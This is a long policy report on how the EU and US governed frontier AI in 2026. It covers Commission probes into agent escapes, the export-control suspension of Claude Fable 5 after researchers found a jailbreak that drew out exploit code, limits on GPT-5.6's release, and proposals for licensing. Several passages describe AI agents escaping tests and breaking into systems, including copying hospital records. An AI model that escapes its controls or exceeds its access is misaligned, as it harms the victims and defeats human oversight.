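The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. It had not yet imposed a penalty in the case.

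Virkkunen's account shows how much the Office depends on what developers know and choose to report. Engineers and contractors can also report a provider anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the general complaints tool, open to everyone, does not cover the duties of model providers. A neighbour who thinks the household robot's model is dangerous therefore cannot use the tool to complain about that model's risk assessment.

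The EU has also had trouble getting access to models. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, whose distribution abroad the American government had restricted. An EU official conceded that this could happen again (Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*). The Commission's right to demand access is much stronger than any power AISI has, but nobody knows yet how an American company would respond if the Commission demanded a model and the American government forbade the company to share it.

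The Office has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express), and its evaluation unit has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI has a technical staff of similar size but no law to enforce. If a thorough evaluation took six people two months, the unit could complete 36 a year, provided its members did nothing else. Analysts expect 200 or more models above the Illinois threshold by 2030, and all of them would exceed the EU's lower threshold. The Office will therefore have to choose which models to test and rely on the developers' documents for the rest. The EU budget pays for the Office, so developers cannot threaten its funding the way they might threaten a FINRA-style regulator's. However, the Office has to compete with other departments for staff.

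The Commission is also a political body that negotiates trade with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A fine for OpenAI could therefore become part of a trade dispute, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate that is unrelated to safety. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the Office operational independence and more technical staff.

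### Three models that fit the rules badly

The Act may not cover a highly capable agent that a company trains, uses for its own research and never sells. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Benifei and three other members of Parliament conclude that the rules do not cover research and testing. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which requires a model's provider to assess and reduce risks, including those from its development. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the summer's attacks count as failures of risk assessment.

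That theory works better for a model that the company later sells than for one it only ever uses internally. According to recital 97, which explains the Act's scope, the duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes the household robot's software might well be essential to a product, and one that breaks into a hospital and copies patients' records certainly affects people's rights. But the company could argue that it had no duty to tell the Office about the agent until the break-in. The Commission might then win its case against the company but have had no chance to prevent the harm.

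The second difficulty arises when a developer publishes a model's weights and other people modify them. Arab48 reports that the original developer keeps its duties for systemic risk after publication. The people who modify the model are much harder to supervise. Commission guidelines published in July 2025 generally treat them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the robot company's model, that threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests might take 100 million fragments of data, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 33,000 times less.

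Someone who modifies an open-weight model can make it more dangerous without acquiring any of the duties for systemic risk, and may be anonymous. The original developer could have foreseen the modification, so the Commission could fine the developer if its risk assessment ignored that possibility. A recall would achieve little once strangers had copies, so intervention is only really effective before the weights are published.

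A capable model can also stay below the threshold. With 100 billion parameters instead of 500 billion, the robot company's model would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the presumption would not apply. The model might still match larger ones if it had better training data or used more computing power on each answer. The Act still requires a developer to notify the Commission if a model below the threshold has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

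This is a sensible back-up, but the developer makes the first judgement about its own model and has a reason to understate what the model can do. If it does, the Office would have to discover the model's capabilities independently. That is fairly easy for a popular chatbot, which anyone can test. If the robot company put the model only into its robots, outsiders could test it only through the robot, and product law would not require a notified body to examine its general capabilities. Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. As training becomes cheaper, ordinary models will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Office will spend time on them unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

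### Is supervision after notification enough?

Virkkunen defends the Act as a "clear, risk-based and durable framework" that gives innovators legal certainty (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The heavier duties fall only on developers of the most capable models, and nobody needs official approval before releasing a product. If 36 evaluators had to approve every such model in advance, they would either delay harmless models for months or approve some models without examining them properly. An EU licence would also have limited reach, because most leading developers train their models elsewhere. The EU could bar them from selling in Europe, which the Commission can already do in serious cases, but it could not stop them from training a model in California.

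The threat of intervention alone may also change what companies do. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until the company could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

Critics answer that the Commission intervenes too late. The attacks of summer 2026 happened during tests, before the question of approving a product arose. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the attacks showed current safeguards were "entirely inadequate". More than four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the replies of 24 November. In that time a developer can release a new model, and others can copy and modify an old one. The EU has also shelved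 its proposed rules on AI liability, which would have given victims of such an attack more help in court.

Some of this delay arose because the attack took place three weeks before the Commission's powers took effect and the Office had never run such a case. More staff and experience should make the next case faster, but they would not shift the burden of proof. Under the Act, the robot company may sell its model unless the Commission can justify stopping it. A licence would require the company to convince an authority that the model was safe enough before selling it, so the company could not sell the model if the evidence remained unclear.

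The evidence about the most capable models is often unclear, because clean test runs cannot rule out rare failures. The European approach is reasonable where mistakes are small or reversible, as most of the household robot's would be. It is hard to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, or for one whose weights the developer is about to publish. The EU could reduce the problem without a licence by requiring developers to submit a complete risk assessment several weeks before releasing such a model. The Office would have time to read it, run some tests of its own and, if necessary, ask the Commission to use its emergency power while the model was still under the developer's control.

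## The United States in 2026: government control of releases without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026, American officials began to decide which AI models companies could release and who could use them, although Congress had passed no licensing law. They controlled Anthropic's models with an export-control letter and OpenAI's with a request. Both companies complied immediately. The European Commission had a statute to act under, but it did not get answers about that summer's attacks until late November.

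### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic imposed the earliest restriction itself in April, when it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the company offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme whose members use the model to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Anthropic needed no legal authority to hold back its own product, and it set the standard for access. But Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had a restricted cyber model of its own, were already working with government agencies to determine who would get access. The public first got a model of this class in June, with added safeguards.

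The political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes in the online magazine Persuasion how Mythos changed opinion in Washington. Senator Mark Warner told the Senate Banking Committee that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Experts later qualified this account, and AISI had concluded from its own tests only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Warner also worried that the next such model might belong to a less scrupulous company, and he did not think voluntary testing would be enough then.

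On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before they can be sold. The order was much milder. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies had objected to a longer testing period in an earlier draft. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly opposed the draft, and OpenAI reportedly supported it.

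Trump gave several departments 60 days to set up a testing system. Officials would build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the NSA would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Every step was voluntary for developers, who could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

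The trigger is therefore a capability, whereas Illinois and the EU start from the amount of training compute. A model of any size would qualify if it were very good at breaking into computers. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify. The ethical questions that earlier writers wanted a public body to decide also do not affect whether a model qualifies.

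Classifying the benchmark prevents developers from training their models to do well or badly on its questions. But the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that developers will learn their results only "as appropriate", that officials have no deadline for replying, and that developers have little chance of challenging a designation. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

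Trump included a clause under which nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. The clause stops officials from basing a licence on that section but does not ban licensing altogether, and another clause preserves any powers departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

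On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer. Fable's most important safeguards were classifiers that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless material.

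On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

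National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It also warns companies that had built Anthropic's models into their products to expect interruptions. If the household robot had relied on Fable 5 to plan its chores over the internet, it would have lost its planner that Friday evening unless the manufacturer had a second model ready.

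A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had led to the letter. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks, giving the government's side, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the government had turned to export controls as a last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He thought the fault could help make a cyber weapon work.

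Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that less capable models had found the same weaknesses. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export letter could not have withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, later examined Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

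If Anthropic was right, the suspension prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities. This made some people suspect a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after a contract dispute, and he publicly celebrated the letter. Fukuyama nevertheless thought that serious security officials had driven the government's turn towards regulation. Nobody outside the government can determine the motive, because the Commerce Department never published its reasons for treating Fable differently.

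The department lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models Fable 5* (2026)). The department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 later, even though that model had the stronger safeguards. This order would make sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, since a limited number of organisations is easier to vet than the public.

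Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming. According to the Croatian magazine Bug's *SAD ukida izvozne kontrole za Anthropicove modele Mythos i Fable*, co-founder Tom Brown replaced Dario Amodei in the meetings, and officials received him better. Brown promised stronger safeguards instead of arguing again about whether anyone can prevent every jailbreak.

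Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power and staff to help test them. These commitments covered models Anthropic had not yet built, although the dispute had been about one way of prompting one model. A licensing authority can also set conditions, but a statute normally limits what it may ask for.

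### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice. The department can send such a notice privately to one company, requiring a licence for a particular kind of export with immediate effect. According to Just Security, the department has used these notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

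The notice was a poor fit for Anthropic's models. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the notice restricted all foreign nationals, so civilians in countries such as Canada also lost access. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

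If a company "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would plainly release its technology if it handed over the weights. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends questions to Anthropic's servers and receives answers, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay in the Harvard Law Review therefore considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release. It adds that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the existing regulations did not cover it.

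The government could reply that a model's answers gradually give the technology away, because a rival can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing it. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but it takes a lot of work, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the running version as a release of the source code.

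Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. He finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. This theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

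The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls. That left the legal question unresolved, so the department could send a similar letter to another developer and face the same arguments again.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Neither office runs a licensing system, and OpenAI presented the limits as a response to a request.

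*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. Officials approved customers case by case, but it was unclear what a customer had to do to qualify, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want it to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

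CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the government's approval for a broad release, and the company announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone two days later (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The restriction had lasted 13 days and ended after testing and meetings, without any published standard that the model had met.

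### Dean Ball's argument and the government's reply

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in Trump's White House, argued against these measures in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay that he says does not represent OpenAI's views. When Trump signed the June order, Ball had argued that its voluntary tests would become compulsory approval in practice. By the end of the month, he thought this had happened.

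Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew how to get approval, including the officials who gave it. Officials without a standard have no basis for calling a model safe, so he expected the government to refuse every request for a public release until it had a standard. This was too pessimistic, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available within about two weeks of his essay. But each company negotiated its release, and a third developer could not have learned from either case what it would have to do, which supports his point about the missing requirements.

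Ball also explains that even short delays are expensive because a developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose a model would bring in $5.2 billion over 26 weeks, or $200 million a week. An 18-day suspension would cost about $514 million, roughly a tenth of the total. If a rival's model stayed on the market, some customers might switch to it permanently.

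Ball also objected that developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do if only 20 organisations have it. He added that restricted access tends to favour organisations that are already powerful, including the government. He still thought the danger was real. He had warned about catastrophic risks from AI while in the White House, and he blamed colleagues and outside allies who had spent the previous year playing down those risks.

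The White House denied that it was approving models. Shortly before the public release of GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said that the June order barred compulsory licences and that OpenAI had taken part in the tests and meetings voluntarily. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*).

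The White House's description is wrong for Fable 5, because the department required a licence for foreign users and could refuse it. It is formally correct for GPT-5.6, because no law obliged OpenAI to agree to the request. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to take its best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the same treatment. Ball's description of the system as licensing in practice is more accurate.

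### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI had the most relevant experience of any American agency. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Biden administration set up CAISI's system of voluntary pre-release tests, which focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years before the June dispute.

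The administration made little use of this expertise during the first months of the crisis. Ball reports that it hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the center, and that senior officials fired him within a few days. For much of the time after the Mythos announcement, the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball also knew of nobody in the administration with experience building frontier AI.

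Trump's order does not mention the center either. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, in consultation with several bodies, including the Commerce Department. This is defensible because the NSA knows more about attacks on computers than any civilian agency. However, an intelligence agency is used to secrecy and has an interest in obtaining powerful hacking tools for its own work. Giving it the decision also does nothing to build expertise on biological weapons or loss of control.

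By the end of June the center was working again, at least on testing the safeguards of Fable 5 and then GPT-5.6. OpenAI kept experts in Washington, who probably made the tests of GPT-5.6 faster, but officials then relied on the company's own experts to explain the product they were judging, as the FAA had relied on Boeing.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the administration wanted companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the approach "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers:

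1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for example for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

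The layers make sense as a way to run a company, because the internal team may notice when an engineer misses an intrusion, and the auditor may notice if the team has become careless. But all the reports go to the company's own directors, and no public official decides what happens if the auditor finds something alarming. Illinois, by contrast, will require its largest developers to send audit reports to the state. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

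The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Competitors who jointly decide how fast to develop their products may be breaking competition law, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Having a public body set the standards would reduce the companies' legal risk. It would also protect the public better, because the companies share an interest in standards they already meet.

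On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which had suspended Fable 5 and runs the center that tests the models.

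The force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. It is meant to coordinate and report, and Trump's announcement gave it no licensing role. On the day of the accord he had also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. The definition could affect which systems future laws cover if Congress adopted it.

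The accord left the June order and the department's power to send letters in place. The administration also kept restricting the British institute's access to new models until October. Developers continued to release models after the midterm elections of 3 November. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). Because the benchmark is classified, the public cannot tell from such a launch whether the NSA considered the models dangerous or what the company had agreed to.

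### Speed and secrecy, predictability and appeal

Discretion allowed the government to act just three days after the release of Fable 5. No legislature could have acted that quickly, and a regulator that had to publish a draft decision and wait for comments would have needed weeks. Speed matters most when a fault in a model's safeguards becomes known, because attackers can start using it immediately. Some secrecy also makes sense, because officials who published the details of a jailbreak would tell attackers how to use it.

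A government may be right to suspend a model even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose an attack would cause $50 billion of damage and a suspension would cost the developer and its customers $1 billion. If the suspension would prevent the attack, it is worth its cost once the chance of an attack exceeds 2%. But if nine out of ten attackers could do the same thing with another model, the suspension would prevent only a tenth of the expected damage, and the chance of an attack would have to exceed 20%. Officials therefore need to compare the model with others, and they should be able to make a rough comparison within days.

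Officials can also publish the standard for judging jailbreaks while keeping a particular jailbreak secret. During the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique found by Amazon's researchers would score very low on added capability. The government might have disagreed, but with a published scale the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same question. The companies should not write the final version alone, because a lenient scale would suit all of them.

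A published standard would also make it possible to check whether the department treats developers equally. In June, Anthropic could only point out that GPT-5.5 had the same abilities and remained on sale. If the department had been required to apply one test to every developer, it would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well or explain why it treated the two developers differently.

An appeal is harder to provide, because the case may be over before a court can hear it. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, and a lawsuit might have taken longer and angered the officials whose consent it needed. OpenAI had even less to appeal against, since it received only a request. Both companies had a strong incentive to settle, and settling left no ruling for others to rely on. Many users also lost access, but they had almost no say.

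The government could act almost as quickly and still give companies some protection. It could suspend a model immediately for, say, 14 days. To extend the suspension, it would have to give its reasons to a judge or panel with access to classified information, and the developer's lawyers could see the evidence under the same conditions. The government would afterwards publish a summary without the dangerous details. Under such a rule, Fable 5 would still have gone offline on 12 June, but officials would have had to defend the decision by 26 June.

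Only Congress could make such a procedure binding. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to decide when models can be available. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for something similar. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Fukuyama suspects that the job needs a specialised regulator. He thinks Congress made a mistake when it gave control of trucking to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an agency designed for railways, because the two industries work so differently. The Commerce Department had the same kind of problem when it used rules on exporting technology to decide whether people could put questions to a computer in the United States.

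## Proposals for a licence set by statute

Under a statutory licence, a developer would need permission before it trained, used or released a powerful model, and the law would specify who decides, on what evidence and by when. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, but senators, companies and researchers had drafted or outlined several. The proposals differ most in whether officials could refuse permission.

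### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would apply to systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold that Illinois later adopted. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Anyone who released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

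Despite the ban on release, officials could not refuse a model because of its test results. The department would report the risks it found to the developer, who could then release the model however serious those risks were. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't make the developer wait for them. It would in effect guarantee American testers the access that AISI lacks. The fine has no maximum, but the minimum is low. For a model that earns $200 million a week, the minimum would be about 3.5% of revenue.

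The duty to take part begins when a company takes steps to start a training run, but the ban begins only when the company gives somebody outside its custody access to the model. Officials could therefore study a model during training, but could not stop the company from using it internally.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme to collect evidence for permanent rules. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan covering licences, certification and the monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a new compute threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, and by then the threshold might be out of date. A much longer draft from Senator Blackburn's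 office also includes a duty to participate and an evaluation programme, in its title on AI risk.

### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre proposes licences that authorities could refuse. He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes greater requirements for systems that are strong in more of these properties.

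| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Approved safety case that also covers security, controllability and a permanent kill switch |
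| More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition would last until states agreed to lift it. National authorities would decide on everything else, and a developer would need approval wherever people could use the model. Aguirre also wants strict liability for systems that are strong in all three properties, so that victims would not have to prove fault.

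The household robot's planner works for hours without supervision and does many kinds of chores, but it is no expert, so it would count as strong in two properties, autonomy and generality. If the company wanted to replace it with a model that could also do a chemist's job, the company would need approval before training that model. It could dispute this by arguing that its robot has little autonomy because the owner can interrupt it at any time. The authority would need an agreed measure of autonomy to settle this, whereas anyone with the training records can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁷ operations.

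Compute thresholds become outdated quickly as developers learn to get more from each operation. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore propose regulating the companies that develop models instead of each model. Research spending is harder to hide than a model's abilities, and a company that spends heavily probably has several dangerous projects. But a small company that fine-tunes a published model for use as a weapon would escape a rule based on research spending.

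### The proposals of autumn 2026

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects of a federal law. Democrats will control both chambers from January. AI legislation had largely stalled before the elections, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he considers much harder.

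Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill builds on a framework that the company published in June. The framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours.

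The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term danger. The threatened harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Unlike a licence, the draft would let a developer release its model unless the government proved it dangerous. That would protect companies against another letter like the one of June 2026, but the department would find it hard to prove a near-term danger from a model that nobody outside the company has used.

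Amodei (2026) asked for more in a personal essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them: risk assessments before training, internal use and sale; independent tests that can block a model; evaluators inside the company; a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model can help build its successor; and a power to stop training above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards are inadequate. The last would subject training to something like a licence. Anthropic has already adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts 14 days. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

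On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI said its pause in September had been costly while rivals kept working, and it wants common standards so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind. It addressed the proposal to other developers and did not ask for a licensing authority.

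Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce the capability thresholds in Amodei's plan until the measures of capability are finished, and that Amodei himself concedes they are still in development. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Desai's criticism is a good reason to begin with rules that need no capability score, such as those for securing weights and isolating tests.

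*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) assigns the missing measures to public bodies. The standards institute NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with safeguards for each. The levels would be modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do in large banks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants a new agency for security reviews with its own emergency powers, so that officials no longer have to rely on export law for them.

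Other members of Congress think no licence would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### One developer under a full licence

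An article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, identifies three points at which a government could require a licence: when a company acquires the computing hardware, when it trains a model and when it deploys one. A complete system would need more steps, and no current proposal contains all of them, so this example combines several proposals.

In January the company behind the household robot plans a model with two trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. Training it will take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The company notifies the agency of the run's size, location and start date. The agency checks the company's figures against the company's contracts for chips and electricity, and decides only whether the run needs a licence. The company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing the run into three parts and calling two of them fine-tuning. The agency can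 prevent this by adding up the operations from all of a model's training, as Illinois does.

The company then applies for permission to train. It submits a forecast of what the model will be able to do, based on smaller models, and a plan for protecting the weights and stopping the run in an emergency. The agency has 30 days to approve the plan, refuse it or demand changes. If this step fails, the likely cause is a wrong forecast, because the model does not exist yet. Officials cannot confirm that the model will be poor at chemistry, for example, in the way they can confirm that the company has locked the data centre.

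For this reason the agency checks the model again during training. It could use OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations. The measure takes little computation, so the company can calculate it every day. If perplexity falls faster than the company forecast, the agency can pause the run until testers have examined the latest copy. But later training that rewards a model for completing tasks can add abilities with little change in perplexity, so the agency would also need tests of practical skill. A pause also becomes harder to order as the run goes on, because the company has spent more and its machines would stand idle.

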